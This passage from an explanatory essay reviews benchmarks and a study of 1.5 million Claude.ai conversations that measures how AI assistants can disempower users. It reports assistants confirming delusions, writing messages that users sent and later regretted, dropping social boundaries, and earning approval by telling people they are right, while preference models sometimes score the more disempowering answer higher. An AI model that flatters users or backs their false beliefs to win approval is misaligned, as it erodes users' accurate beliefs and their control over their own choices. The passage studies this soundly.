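The choice of judge may also have biased the scores. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations and was also one of the ten models tested, with the second-highest scores. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and came third. A model may score answers like its own too generously, although in a sample of conversations the judge agreed with the majority of outside experts 83% of the time.

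ImpactBench also includes measures adapted from HumanAgencyBench, and the models it tested passed 73% of the helpful ones and 46% of the harmful ones. Because the conversations, scoring and models all changed, the apparent improvement on the 2025 scores isn't evidence of progress.

Neither benchmark gave the deployer an interest that conflicted with the user's. A model that invites a user to keep talking might be trying to please them, copying the way people end conversations, or doing what earned its maker money in training. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester could run the tracking test with one user who enjoys talking and has hours free, and another who has to get up at five.

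### What users approve of

Simulated users can't come to depend on an assistant, so it's also important to study real ones. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. AI models rated and summarised the conversations so the researchers didn't have to read people's private chats.

By their definition, an interaction disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own or her actions less in keeping with her values. London and Heidari instead look at the options a person has. Suppose Vera asks the assistant to write to the sheltered housing manager, sends the letter unread and later feels that it turned down a flat she wanted to think about. She had the option of writing the letter herself, but sending this one did not fit her values.

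Sharma and colleagues could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this with the influence of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about their own health. That influence is dangerous only if the doctor fails to act in the patient's interests. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000.

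The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write romantic messages for them, word for word, over dozens of exchanges. The researchers also found signs of actual harm to people's beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to their actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

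These figures are uncertain in both directions. The true number could be higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back and say so. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

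The study comes closest to the control test because it records how hard some users would find it to do without Claude. A few asked it whether to shower or eat first, and some worried about running out of messages. People like these would find it hard to switch Claude off even if it began to work against them. But nobody changed Claude's goal to see whether these users would notice, and a single transcript doesn't show who else they could turn to.

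In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by predicting how much people will like them. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

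This suggests how an assistant could end up working against its users without anyone wanting a fee. If training rewards approval, and people approve of being told they are right, a model may learn to tell them so regardless of its constitution. Most people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported kept believing them, so they would have had no reason to rate the conversation badly. But some people may simply want to hand over a decision, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

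In the same feedback data, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, and in HumanAgencyBench the Claude 4 models were the ones that stopped maintaining social boundaries with users. The two findings are consistent, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model, because the people giving feedback may have changed or come to trust Claude more.

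In these data, users' approval did not always match their interests, but no researcher created that mismatch, so the study can't show that Claude was pursuing approval. Here too, Anthropic would need to train a second copy of the model without users' ratings to see whether the ratings were the cause.
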